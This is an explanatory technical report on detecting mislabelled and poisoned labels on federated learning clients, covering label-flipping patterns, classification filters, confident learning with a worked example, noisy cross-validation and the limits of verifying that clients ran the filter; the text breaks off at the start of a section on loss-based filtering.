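# Detecting mislabelled training data on federated learning clients, and why detection fails when most labels are wrong

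## Federated learning, wrong labels and who runs the check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without the clients sharing that data. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends the result to a central server, which combines the copies into a shared global model. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) names three deployments: next-word prediction in Google's Gboard keyboard, speech recognition in Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese online bank.

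Many of these models learn from labelled samples. A sample pairs an input, such as an image of a handwritten digit, with a label, such as "seven". A sample is mislabelled when its given label, the one recorded in the dataset, differs from its true label, the one it ought to have. The noise rate is the share of mislabelled samples, either in a client's whole dataset or in one class. A model trained on mislabelled samples learns to repeat the errors, and in federated learning one client's errors can affect everyone who uses the global model. A label filter is any procedure that flags samples that are probably mislabelled so that the client can drop or correct them before training.

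### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard procedure for federated learning, in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round works as follows.

1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends each of them the current parameters of the global model.
2. Each chosen client splits its dataset into small batches and trains the model on them by gradient descent, for a fixed number of passes.
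3. The client sends its new parameters to the server. The samples stay where they are.
4. The server averages what it has received and weights each client by the size of its dataset.

If every client takes part, client *k* holds *n_k* samples and all clients together hold *n*, the new global model is

w(new) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · w_k

where w_k stands for the parameters that client *k* sent back. The next round starts from there.

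A client's weight depends on how many samples it has, not on the quality of its labels. A client with 1,000 of 10,000 samples counts for a tenth of the average even if half its labels are wrong. In *Overcoming Noisy and Irrelevant Data in Federated Learning*, Tuor, Wang and colleagues (2020) weight each client by the number of samples left after filtering. If that client drops 400 samples and the others drop none, its weight falls to 600 of 9,600, or about 6%.

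The server cannot look at the labels because the client never uploads its dataset. The server receives a long list of parameter values, produced by many training steps over many samples. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning*, show how a single label affects these values. For one sample, the training error at the output for class *i* is p_i − y_i, where p_i is the probability that the model gives to class *i*, and y_i is 1 for the given label and 0 for every other class. If an image of a 0 carries the label 2, training raises the probability of 2 and lowers the probability of 0. The parameter values that reach the server already combine such effects from all the client's samples.

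Updates do leak some information. McMahan and colleagues point out that in a simple text model that only records which words occur, the non-zero gradients show exactly which words the user typed. But judging a label means comparing it with its input, and the server has no inputs. It can do a coarser check by screening the updates for clients that look odd as a whole. In their survey *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) call the clients' datasets "uninspectable", which is about right from the server's position.

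### Where wrong labels come from, and what they look like

The most ordinary source of wrong labels is annotation error. McMahan and colleagues recommend federated learning for tasks where labels follow from what users do anyway. For example, the next word someone types is the label for a next-word model, and deleting a photo labels it as unwanted. Nobody has to annotate this data separately, but every typo or accidental deletion also becomes a label. Tuor and colleagues add a case where the label "0" can mean different things in different contexts and the system cannot tell them apart, even though nobody has made a mistake in the usual sense.

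Tuor and colleagues mention that third parties can also supply a client with mislabelled data. They treat this as noise, but a data feed or labelling contractor is also a natural target for an attacker, who can then corrupt the client's labels without touching the client's software.

A client may also poison its own data deliberately. Jebreel and colleagues give the examples of spam relabelled as non-spam and fraudulent transactions relabelled as honest ones. The attack takes no expertise and little computation, since the attacker edits the labels once, before training, and then follows the protocol. In a centralised setting, someone may look through the data, so a careful attacker has reason to keep the labels plausible. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, a 2020 survey, notes that this constraint does not apply when the victim cannot see the attacker's data, as in federated learning.

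Different sources of wrong labels can produce identical datasets. Six hundred zeros labelled 2 look the same whether a careless annotator, a bribed contractor or the device's owner assigned the labels. Errors can also be classified by their pattern, and four patterns recur in the literature.

In one-way flipping, every sample of a source class is given the label of a target class, and the inputs don't change. For example, all of a client's images of 0 are labelled 2, while its images of 2 keep their correct label. Swapping exchanges the labels of two classes, so that 0s are labelled 1 and 1s are labelled 0. In *Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Ovi and Gangopadhyay (2025) use both patterns in different experiments and call both label flipping.

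A noise rate means little unless its denominator is stated. Suppose a client's dataset contains ten equally common digits. If the client labels all its 0s as 2s, 10% of the dataset is mislabelled, but so are 100% of the images of 0 and half of the samples labelled 2. If it instead swaps the labels 0 and 1, 20% of the dataset is mislabelled, but every sample labelled 0 or 1 is wrong.

Random label noise has no fixed target, so one image of a 7 might be labelled 3 and the next 9. *PPFPL* (2025), a proposal for defending federated learning against poisoned data, models malicious clients as mislabelling data this way to lower the model's overall performance. Honest mistakes are probably spread less evenly across the labels, since a tired annotator will confuse a 4 with a 9 more often than with a 0.

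Dirty labelling adds irrelevant inputs to the dataset under the task's own labels. Ovi and Gangopadhyay trained one client on pictures of buses, helicopters and tanks labelled as digits. No digit is a correct label for these pictures, so a filter can only drop them. Tuor and colleagues call this open-set noise, in contrast to closed-set noise, where the true label is one of the task's classes. Their own example is harder to catch because the labels are correct. It has printed digits in a dataset meant for handwriting, where a printed 3 labelled 3 is still of no use for the task.

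### What flipping does to the global model

Ovi and Gangopadhyay measured the damage from one-way flipping in a simulation with 15 clients, all training LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network. They chose the malicious clients at random, repeated the runs and averaged the results. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, they flipped the label 0 to 2 and the label 1 to 5. They tracked source-class recall and target-class precision. For the first flip, recall is the share of real 0s in the test set that the global model recognises as 0, and precision is the share of images classified as 2 that really are 2s. Flipping lowers both because the model classifies some 0s as 2s.

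With 40% of the clients malicious, source-class recall on MNIST fell from 0.99 to 0.73 and target-class precision from 0.98 to 0.78. The tests on CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs in ten classes, used label flips such as frog to horse and up to 50% malicious clients. Overall accuracy dropped by only 0.06, but target-class precision dropped by about 0.24 and source-class recall by about 0.65.

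The small drop in overall accuracy mostly reflects the large drop in one class's recall. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up a tenth of the test images, so a loss of 0.65 in one class's recall takes 0.065 off the overall accuracy. An operator who watches only overall accuracy would see a slightly worse model, even though the model has lost most of its ability to recognise one class.

Smaller shares of attackers also do harm. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) found that source-class recall dropped by about 10% when 4% of clients were malicious and by about 20% when 10% were. The harm depends heavily on the dataset. With 30% of clients malicious, source-class recall fell to 19.7% on CIFAR-10 but only to 58.2% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images.

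Shejwalkar and colleagues think such shares of poisoning clients are hardly realistic. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million Android devices. When the researchers set the share of poisoning clients at 0.1%, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 85.1% under plain averaging with no defence. A simple cap on how many samples each client may contribute worked well against data poisoning. For training among a few dozen organisations, they found data poisoning completely ineffective. They also doubt that cruder manipulation of the updates is a major risk there, since contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software.

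This is a serious objection to the usual experiments, but it applies less widely than it may seem to. Shejwalkar and colleagues studied untargeted attacks, which aim to make the model worse at everything, and they measured overall accuracy, which changes little when an attack targets a single class. Their argument also concerns what an attacker can afford, which doesn't limit honest mistakes. A labelling contractor who misread the instructions could mislabel the same class at half the hospitals in a consortium, and no contract between the hospitals would prevent it.

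### The client checks itself

The label filters covered in this report run on the client, so whom they protect depends on who corrupted the labels and whether that party also controls the client's software.

An honest client will run the filter as designed because it benefits from catching bad data, whether the cause is annotation error or an attack on its supplier. An attacker who controls only the data feed cannot switch the filter off, but can adapt to it, for instance by corrupting most of a class instead of a few samples. The filter offers no protection against a client that intends to poison the global model, because that client can skip the filter or run it and still train on the flagged samples.

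Tuor and colleagues explicitly assume that clients are "trusted and cooperative" and volunteer to clean their data for each task. Ovi and Gangopadhyay are less clear. They state that they trust the server and the communication channels, but they don't say whether they trust the clients. They refer to malicious clients and clients under attack almost interchangeably, yet their preventive method, confident federated learning, asks each client to check its own labels. To test the method, they altered the labels of a few clients and then ran the filter on those clients. This is a fair test for honest clients with corrupted data, but it doesn't cover clients that are unwilling to run the filter.

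They do suggest that a client may send the server a "health score" for its dataset, so that the server can monitor the label check from outside. But the client computes this score itself, and a client willing to falsify labels would probably falsify the score too.

Jebreel and colleagues assume the opposite, that the server is honest and the clients may be malicious and may collude, so they run the defence on the server. In the ordinary case, they also have to assume that attackers make up at most half of the clients that hold samples of the source class.

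A client may skip the filter even if it isn't hostile. Filtering takes computing time, and under Tuor and colleagues' weighting it also lowers the client's weight in the average. In the life cycle that Li and colleagues describe, the service provider distributes rewards according to each client's contribution. If contribution is measured by quantity of data, a client has a reason to keep its doubtful samples.

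### Proving that the filter ran

A server could require clients to prove that they filtered their labels. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Several papers apply such proofs to federated learning or to model training, but none of these papers proves that label filtering was done.

*zkDL* (2023) proves that a training step was computed correctly, in under a second per batch for a network of 10 million parameters, but the proof is equally valid when the labels are wrong. In *Zero-Knowledge Proof-Based Consensus for Blockchain-Secured Federated Learning* (2025), a client proves that its model reaches a claimed accuracy on a public dataset. This comes closer to detecting wrong labels, since they lower accuracy, but a client that labelled all its 0s as 2s could still get the other nine digits right and score around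 90%. *ZKP-FedEval* (2025) lets a client prove that the loss on its own test data (a measure of the model's error) is below a threshold, but the client also supplies the labels for that data. In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, by Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), the server instead proves to the clients that it excluded outlying updates and averaged the rest as agreed.

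Trusted hardware can do more to show whether clients cleaned their data as agreed. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) runs each step of a client's work in a protected environment on the processor. After each step, the hardware signs a record containing cryptographic hashes of the input data, the code and the output. If the clients have agreed to clean their data before training, the hash of the training data must match the hash of the cleaning step's output, and the hash of the cleaning code must match that of the agreed version. If a client skipped the step or altered the code, an auditor finds the mismatch without seeing the data.

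Guo and colleagues tested a cleaning step that uses a classifier to remove toxic text. It took 257 seconds per client and added 2% to the training time of GPT-2, a small language model. A label filter that has to train several models would take longer. They reject zero-knowledge proofs for this purpose because the proofs slow the computation by orders of magnitude. Their full design needs changes to the processor's firmware that only the manufacturer can make, so their prototype runs on existing AMD hardware with somewhat weaker guarantees.

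They also say that they do not try to detect whether a dataset was poisoned before training began. A client could run a dataset with mostly wrong labels through a genuine filter on certified hardware and receive a valid record for the output.

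## Checking labels with cross-validated predictions

A client has no second set of labels to check its own against, so it can train a model on part of its dataset and use it to predict the labels of the rest. If the model predicts "two" for an image labelled "zero", either the model or the label is wrong. The client repeats this, holding back a different part each time, until it has a prediction for every sample. Statisticians call this procedure cross-validation, and researchers used it to find wrong labels long before federated learning existed.

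### Classification filters

Brodley and Friedl (2011) described an early version, the classification filter, in *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data*, which first appeared in 1999. They split the training data into n parts. For each part, they train m learning algorithms on the other n − 1 parts, and each resulting classifier predicts the labels of the part held back. A classifier tags a sample as mislabelled if its prediction differs from the given label. Their experiments used four parts and three algorithms, which were a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training sample) and a linear machine (which scores each class by a weighted sum of the input's features).

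The three classifiers then vote. A majority filter discards a sample if at least two of them tag it, and a consensus filter discards it only if all three do. Suppose each classifier wrongly tags 20% of the correctly labelled samples, and the classifiers make mistakes independently. A majority filter then discards 3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ ≈ 10% of these samples, and a consensus filter discards only 0.2³ ≈ 1%. But a consensus filter also keeps more mislabelled samples, because it keeps any sample that even one classifier fails to tag. If each classifier misses 20% of the mislabelled samples, a majority filter misses about 10% of them and a consensus filter misses 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%.

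Real classifiers tend to misclassify the same samples, so voting helps less than in this calculation. Brodley and Friedl tested the filters on five datasets, including one for classifying land cover from satellite measurements. They asked experts which classes people tend to confuse and introduced errors only between those classes. The table gives their land-cover results. The detection rate is the share of mislabelled samples that the filter flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correctly labelled samples that it flags.

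| Noise rate in the confusable classes | Noise rate in the whole dataset | Majority: detection rate | Majority: false-positive rate | Consensus: detection rate | Consensus: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | 95% | 16% | 86% | 6% |
| 20% | 14.2% | 82% | 20% | 58% | 7% |
| 40% | 29.4% | 63% | 29% | 34% | 10% |

The researchers counted only the errors they had introduced, so some of these "false positives" may be real errors in the original labels. Still, at 20% noise the majority filter discarded about 895 of 3,063 samples, and the researchers had corrupted the labels of only 357 of those.

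Losing that much good data did surprisingly little harm. On the land-cover data, a nearest-neighbour classifier reached 87.3% accuracy without added noise. With 20% noise in the confusable classes, accuracy fell to 76.5%, and majority filtering raised it to 85.0%. Across all five datasets, filtering kept accuracy close to its noise-free level up to 20% noise, and on two datasets of outdoor images up to 30%. On a dataset of credit applications, filtering stopped helping at about 30% noise, and at 40% the consensus filter made the final classifier slightly worse than using no filter.

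These percentages are again shares of the confusable classes. On an image dataset of country roads, the nominal 40% amounted to 52% of the whole dataset. Majority filtering still raised a decision tree's accuracy from 59.0% to 77.4%, close to the 80.0% it reached without added noise. The errors were spread over several wrong classes, so the true label was probably still the most common one in many places.

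Overall, the majority filter gave better final accuracy than the consensus filter, so Brodley and Friedl concluded that keeping bad data hurts more than losing good data. They recommend consensus voting when data is scarce, as it is on many federated clients.

### Why the model must not have seen the sample

A single model trained on the whole dataset can't be used to check the labels, even though it takes less computation than cross-validation, because it can reproduce the labels it was trained on. With a nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, each training sample is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier returns the given label even when that label is wrong.

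Neural networks can also memorize wrong labels. *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2019) starts from the earlier finding that deep networks have enough capacity to fit even random labels. If an image of a 0 is labelled 2, a network that has trained on it enough times may give the label 2 a probability of 0.99 because it has memorized the image. A network that never trained on the image can only use what it learned from other images, so it will probably predict 0 if most of the other 0s are labelled correctly.

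An out-of-sample prediction is a prediction for a sample that the model did not train on. A client also has to check for near-duplicates, such as photographs from one burst with the same wrong label. If some of them are in the training part and others are held out, the model can still learn the wrong label from the training photographs and predict it for the held-out ones.

### Confident learning

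A classification filter uses only the class that each classifier predicts. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) also use the predicted probabilities. Their method, which they released as the cleanlab software package, works with any model that outputs a probability for each class. Its inputs are the given labels and the out-of-sample probabilities.

A sample's self-confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its given label. A low value suggests a wrong label, but the threshold depends on the class. A model may give most cats a probability near 0.9 and most dogs only about 0.5, because it is overconfident about cats or because dogs are harder to recognise. A probability of 0.45 is then fairly strong evidence for the label "dog" but weak evidence for "cat".

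Confident learning therefore sets a separate threshold for each class. If X_j is the set of samples with the given label j, and p(j; x) is the out-of-sample probability of class j for sample x, the threshold is the average self-confidence in that set:

t_j = (1 / |X_j|) · Σ p(j; x), summed over all x in X_j

The client then guesses each sample's true class by comparing its probabilities with the thresholds:

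1. If exactly one class reaches its threshold, the sample counts towards that class.
2. If several classes reach their thresholds, the sample counts towards the one with the highest probability.
3. If no class reaches its threshold, the sample isn't counted at all.

The results go into a table called the confident joint. Its entry C[i][j] is the number of samples with the given label i that count towards class j. Entries on the diagonal count labels that are probably correct, and all other entries count suspected errors. Because of the third rule, an input that resembles none of the classes may not be counted at all. This makes the estimate more robust, but the filter can then miss a mislabelled picture of a bus among handwritten digits.

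### A worked example

Suppose a client has twelve photographs, four each with the labels cat, dog and horse. The invented probabilities below are out-of-sample predictions.

| Sample | Given label | p(cat) | p(dog) | p(horse) | Classes at or above threshold | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.02 | cat | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | cat | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 | cat | cat |
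| 4 | cat | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | dog | **dog** |
| 5 | dog | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | dog | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | dog | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | horse | **horse** |
| 8 | dog | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | none | not counted |
| 9 | horse | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 | horse | horse |
| 10 | horse | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.62 | horse | horse |
| 11 | horse | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.52 | dog, horse | horse |
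| 12 | horse | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.16 | cat | **cat** |

The threshold for cat is the average of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.50, which is 0.80. The same calculation gives 0.40 for dog and 0.50 for horse.

Samples 4, 7 and 12 count towards a class other than their given label, so they are the suspected errors. A filter that flags every disagreement between the label and the most probable class would choose samples 7, 8 and 12 instead. It would miss sample 4, where "cat" is slightly more probable than "dog". Confident learning flags sample 4 because 0.50 is unusually low for a cat and 0.45 is rather high for a dog. It does not flag sample 8, whose most probable class is cat, because a probability of 0.40 is too low to count the sample as a cat.

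Sample 11 shows how the tie rule works. Both dog and horse reach their thresholds, and horse has the higher probability, so the sample keeps its label.

The confident joint for this example is:

| Given label | Counts as cat | Counts as dog | Counts as horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| horse | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The dog row adds up to three although four samples carry that label. To estimate how labels and true classes are distributed over the whole dataset, confident learning scales each row to the number of samples that actually have the label, then divides by the size n of the dataset:

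Q[i][j] = (C[i][j] / Σ_k C[i][k]) · |X_i| / n

The dog row becomes 0, 2.67 and 1.33 samples, or 0, 0.22 and 0.11 of the dataset. The off-diagonal entries add up to about 0.28, so the client would estimate that 28% of its dataset is mislabelled.

### From the estimate to a cleaned dataset

Northcutt and colleagues compare five ways to choose which samples to remove. The baseline removes every sample whose most probable class differs from its label. Their default removes the samples off the diagonal of the confident joint, which are samples 4, 7 and 12 here.

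The other methods use Q to decide how many samples to remove and then rank the candidates. Pruning by class removes the estimated number of errors from each labelled class, starting with the samples with the lowest self-confidence. Pruning by noise rate handles each pair of classes separately. If Q gives an estimate of 50 horses labelled dog, it removes the 50 samples labelled dog for which the probability of horse exceeds that of dog by the widest margin. The last method removes only the samples that both of these methods would remove. In the small example, all three remove the same three samples as the default if the client rounds 1.33 down to 1.

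Removing samples changes the balance between classes, so Northcutt and colleagues weight the remaining samples of each class in training. The weight is the estimated number of true members of the class divided by the number of them that are labelled correctly. The example contains an estimated 3.67 dogs, of which 2.67 are labelled dog, so each remaining dog gets a weight of about 1.4.

### When it finds exactly the wrong labels

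Northcutt and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, confident learning can find every label error and flag nothing else. They assume that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the sample's true class. Leopards may be mislabelled as jaguars more often than as bathtubs, but a blurry leopard must be just as likely to be mislabelled as a clear one. Human annotators probably violate this assumption often, but an attacker who relabels randomly chosen 0s as 2s satisfies it.

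The theorems also restrict the noise matrix. Its entry in row i and column j is the probability that a sample of true class j receives the label i, so the diagonal entries are the probabilities of a correct label.

The simplest theorem assumes that the model's probabilities are ideal, meaning they match the noise rates exactly. If annotators label 80% of the 0s correctly and 20% as 2s, the model must give every image of a 0 a probability of 0.8 for 0 and 0.2 for 2. The theorem also assumes that each diagonal entry in the matrix of noise rates is the largest in its column and in its row. The column condition means that the correct label is the most common one for each true class. The row condition means that annotators give each label to members of its own class at a higher rate than to members of any other class. Under these assumptions, the confident joint separates right and wrong labels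 exactly, and Q matches the true distribution up to rounding.

No real model is ideal, so a further theorem allows each probability to have its own error, as long as the error leaves it on the same side of the threshold as the ideal value. If the threshold for dog is 0.8 and the ideal probability of dog for a photograph is 0.9, the model's value can be off by up to about 0.1. The theorem also requires that no sample reach two thresholds at once. It no longer needs the column condition, but each diagonal entry must still be the largest in its row.

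The row condition can hold even when most labels in a class are wrong. Suppose a client labels 60% of its 0s as 2s and makes no other mistakes. It gives the label 2 to 60% of the 0s and all of the 2s, and the label 0 to 40% of the 0s and none of the 2s, so the condition holds. If the client also labels 60% of its 2s as 0s, it gives the label 2 to 60% of the 0s but only 40% of the 2s, and the condition fails.

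But the theorem guarantees little under one-way flipping, even at low noise rates. If 20% of the 0s are labelled 2, the ideal probability of 0 is 0.8 for every image of a 0. Every sample labelled 0 is a real 0, so the threshold for 0 is also 0.8. Because the gap between the two is zero, the theorem tolerates no error that varies from sample to sample. The filter may still work well, but that depends on the errors the model actually makes, so it has to be tested by experiment.

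### The CIFAR-10 results

Northcutt and colleagues tested confident learning on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, and four-fold cross-validation. They corrupted 20%, 40% or 70% of the training labels, with noise rates that varied between pairs of classes. The table shows test accuracy after training on the cleaned data when the noise affected every pair of classes.

| Method | 20% noise | 40% noise | 70% noise |
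|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 78.4% | 60.2% | 27.0% |
| Remove all disagreements with the most probable class | 89.6% | 83.9% | 31.5% |
| Confident learning, default method | 91.1% | 86.7% | 32.4% |
| Iterative noisy cross-validation | 87.8% | 84.4% | 28.3% |

The rival methods in this comparison date from 2019 or earlier, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest. The small gap between the second and third rows is still useful. At 40% noise, removing every example whose label disagrees with its prediction gains almost 24 points over no cleaning, and the thresholds add fewer than three. Most of the benefit came from out-of-sample predictions, which Brodley and Friedl were already using.

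At 20% noise, the default method found 86% of the wrong labels, and 67% of the samples it flagged were mislabelled. For 50,000 training images, this means removing about 8,600 wrong labels and about 4,200 correct ones.

Flags on real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the true labels. Northcutt and colleagues inspected 500 randomly chosen images that pruning by noise rate had flagged in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. They found that 58% had a wrong label, showed several objects, or fit overlapping classes such as "projectile" and "missile". The method also flagged sarcastic reviews in a set of Amazon reviews labelled by star rating. Their ratings were correct, but a simple word-based model classified the sarcastic praise as positive.

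### What happens when the model learns the errors too

The theory of confident learning assumes a model that outputs the noise rates as probabilities, whereas Chen and colleagues assume a network that reproduces the noise in its predictions. In their method, noisy cross-validation, they split a dataset containing wrong labels into two random halves, train a network on one half, and keep the samples in the other half whose given label matches the prediction. They then swap the halves and repeat.

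Their central assumption is that a network with enough capacity reproduces the label noise of its training half when it predicts labels for the other half. If annotators label 35% of the cats as dogs, the network will also predict "dog" for 35% of the cats it has never seen, and which cats it gets wrong is independent of which ones the annotators got wrong. To test this, they trained ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 until it converged, choosing a large network to show the worst case. The pattern of its mistakes closely matched the pattern of the noise, even with 70% of the labels replaced at random.

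The quality of the retained set follows from this assumption. In pairwise flipping, a share e of each class carries one particular wrong label, so e is the noise rate in every class and in the whole dataset. The filter keeps a sample in two situations. Either the label and the prediction are both right, which happens with probability (1 − e)², or both are wrong in the same way, which happens with probability e². The share of correct labels in the retained set is therefore

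(1 − e)² / ((1 − e)² + e²)

The filter retains a share 1 − e of all correctly labelled samples. If the wrong labels are spread evenly over all other classes, the network and the annotator rarely give the same wrong label. For c classes, e² in the formula then becomes e² / (c − 1).

| Noise rate e | Correct labels in the retained set, pairwise flipping | Correct labels in the retained set, random noise over ten classes | Correctly labelled samples retained |
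|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

With pairwise flipping, the filter raises the share of correct labels at a noise rate of 0.2, leaves it unchanged at 0.5 and lowers it from 40% to 31% at 0.6. With random noise at 0.6, it doubles the share from 40% to 80%. Chen and colleagues show that, for both kinds of noise, the retained set is cleaner than the original as long as the correct label is the most frequent one in each class. For ten classes with random noise, this condition holds up to a noise rate of 0.9.

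The same assumptions imply that, under pairwise flipping, half of the discarded samples are correctly labelled, whatever the noise rate. A sample has a correct label but a wrong prediction with probability (1 − e) · e, and a wrong label but a correct prediction with the same probability. At e = 0.2, the client would discard 32% of its dataset, made up of equal numbers of correctly labelled and mislabelled samples.

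Chen and colleagues also estimate the noise rate, e, from how often labels and predictions agree. With pairwise flipping, the agreement rate is (1 − e)² + e², which is 0.52 for both e = 0.4 and e = 0.6. An agreement rate of 52% therefore cannot distinguish a client with 40% wrong labels from one with 60%.

The difference from confident learning arises from how the network turns noise into predictions. At e = 0.35, an ideal model in Northcutt and colleagues' sense gives every cat a probability of 0.65 for cat and 0.35 for dog. Its most probable class is always cat, so it exposes every wrong label. A network that has memorised its training data predicts "dog" with full confidence for 35% of the cats. Real networks fall between the two. When Chen and colleagues switched to the smaller ResNet-32 and trained it for only 50 passes, the filter did better than the formula predicts. A client running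 such a filter should therefore prefer a modest network and stop training early.

The formula also assumes that annotators and the network err independently, which is optimistic for honest mistakes. If a person labels an ambiguous 4 as a 9, the network is likely to predict 9 too, and the filter then keeps the wrong label.

Chen and colleagues repeat the procedure to recover more of the correctly labelled samples, in a method called iterative noisy cross-validation. In each iteration, the network also trains on the samples that passed the check earlier, and the filter removes the samples with the highest loss. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, four iterations retained about 90% of the correctly labelled samples, and about 10% of the retained set was still mislabelled. According to the formula, a single round would retain only half of the correctly labelled samples. The repetition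 is slow. On the same machine, Northcutt and colleagues measured more than 20 hours for the iterative method, including final training, and less than three for confident learning.

*An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels* (Wen, Kalander and colleagues, 2021) instead collects several predicted labels for each sample. It uses the entropy of these predictions, a measure of how much they disagree, to weight the given label and the predicted label in training. A doubtful label can therefore count partially, so the method doesn't have to either keep the sample as labelled or drop it.

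### Confident learning on a federated client

All these methods assume that one party holds the whole dataset. Ovi, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Confident federated learning to tackle label flipped data poisoning attacks*, moved confident learning to the individual client, and Ovi and Gangopadhyay describe the algorithm in more detail. It adds a label check to federated averaging before a client's first local training and changes little else:

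1. The client splits its own dataset into K parts, or folds, and trains K separate copies of the model, each on all folds but one. Each copy predicts class probabilities for the fold that it has not seen.
2. The client computes the thresholds and the confident joint from these probabilities and discards the suspected errors.
3. The client trains the global model on the remaining samples and may send its health score along with the new parameters.

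Ovi and Gangopadhyay give no formula for the health score. A natural choice would be the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, which estimates the share of correct labels and is 72% in the worked example. They report that the filter detects mislabelled samples with over 85% accuracy when no more than about 35% of the labels are flipped.

If the client skips the K copies in later rounds and checks its labels with the current global model, the predictions are no longer out-of-sample, because that model has already learned from those labels. This matters more when the client is one of a handful of hospitals than when it is one of thousands of clients.

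### The cost in computation

With K = 5, the client trains five extra models, each on four fifths of the data. One pass for all five processes as many samples as four passes over the full dataset. In general, K-fold cross-validation multiplies the computation per pass by K − 1. Two folds need no more computation than ordinary training, but each model then learns from only half the data. A four-fold filter with Brodley and Friedl's three algorithms needs twelve classifiers.

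In Ovi and Gangopadhyay's simulations, a client makes only one pass over its data in each round. If each of its five copies needs ten passes over its four-fifths of the data to give useful predictions, the label check takes as much computation as 40 rounds of local training. The check runs before training, so the client has to do it only once unless its data changes. A hospital with a server could manage that, and a phone could run it overnight while charging. A phone that collects new data every day would have to repeat the check.

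A pre-trained model can remove most of this computation. Northcutt and colleagues checked WebVision, a set of over a million web images in 1,000 classes, in three minutes on a laptop. They used a network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, not on WebVision's labels, so all its predictions were out-of-sample without cross-validation. This only works if someone has already trained a suitable model for the client's classes.

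### Classes with only a few samples

Ovi and Gangopadhyay recommend stratified folds, which contain each class in about the same proportion. This works if the client has enough samples of each class to distribute. If a client has three images of a 7 and uses five folds, two folds contain no 7, and the model that checks each 7 was trained on only the other two. If the client has a single 7, the model that checks it was trained on none, so it will give the label 7 a probability near zero even if the label is correct.

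Confident learning's thresholds do not solve this. If a class has only one sample, its threshold is that sample's self-confidence, say 0.01. The sample therefore always reaches its own class's threshold, but if the model also gives class 1 a high enough probability, the tie rule assigns the sample to class 1 and the filter flags it.

The low threshold for class 7 can also lead to correct labels in other classes being flagged. Suppose the threshold for class 1 is 0.90, and a correctly labelled 1 has a probability of 0.85 for class 1 and 0.02 for class 7. It misses the threshold for class 1 but reaches the one for class 7. If it reaches no other threshold, confident learning counts it as a 7 and flags its label.

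Northcutt and colleagues claim that the thresholds make their method robust to imbalanced classes, and they tested it on Amazon reviews, of which 79% had five stars and only 9% had one. But their training sets had at least 500,000 reviews, so even the rarest rating had tens of thousands of examples. The test doesn't address the problem of small clients, which have few samples in absolute terms.

Brodley and Friedl's fifth dataset records the severity of bush fires on a scale from 1 (no fire) to 8, and about 70% of the days belong to class 1. Before the researchers had added any noise, the majority filter kept 84% of class 1 but reduced class 2 from 373 samples to about 24, class 5 from 101 to about 2, and class 7 from 9 to none. The researchers suspect that the features cannot separate the fire classes or that the original severity ratings are too subjective. A decision tree's accuracy still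 rose from 62.0% to 70.6% after filtering, because a classifier that nearly always predicts "no fire" is right on about 70% of days.

Federated learning makes such losses more likely because clients often hold non-IID data, with many samples of some classes and very few of others. A client's three images of a 7 may matter to the global model because they are unusual, and a filter that deletes them leaves the client with nothing to contribute on that class. The simplest precaution is to ignore flags in any class that has fewer samples than there are folds or, better, fewer than a few dozen samples. Any wrong labels in those classes then remain unless the client checks them by hand.

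## Checking labels by their training loss

A loss filter needs only one model, whereas cross-validation needs several extra ones, each trained on only part of the client's data. The filter can use the model the client already trains for the server. The client measures how badly this model predicts each given label (the loss) and flags the samples with the highest loss.

The usual measure is the cross-entropy loss. If the model assigns the probability p to a sample's given label, the loss for that sample is

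ℓ = −ln p

A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, 0.5 gives 0.69 and 0.01 gives 4.6. Since p is the sample's self-confidence, the samples with the highest loss are those with the lowest self-confidence. Unlike in confident learning, the model has usually trained on the samples the client is checking, so the client has to compute the losses before the model memorises the wrong labels.

### Why correct labels come first

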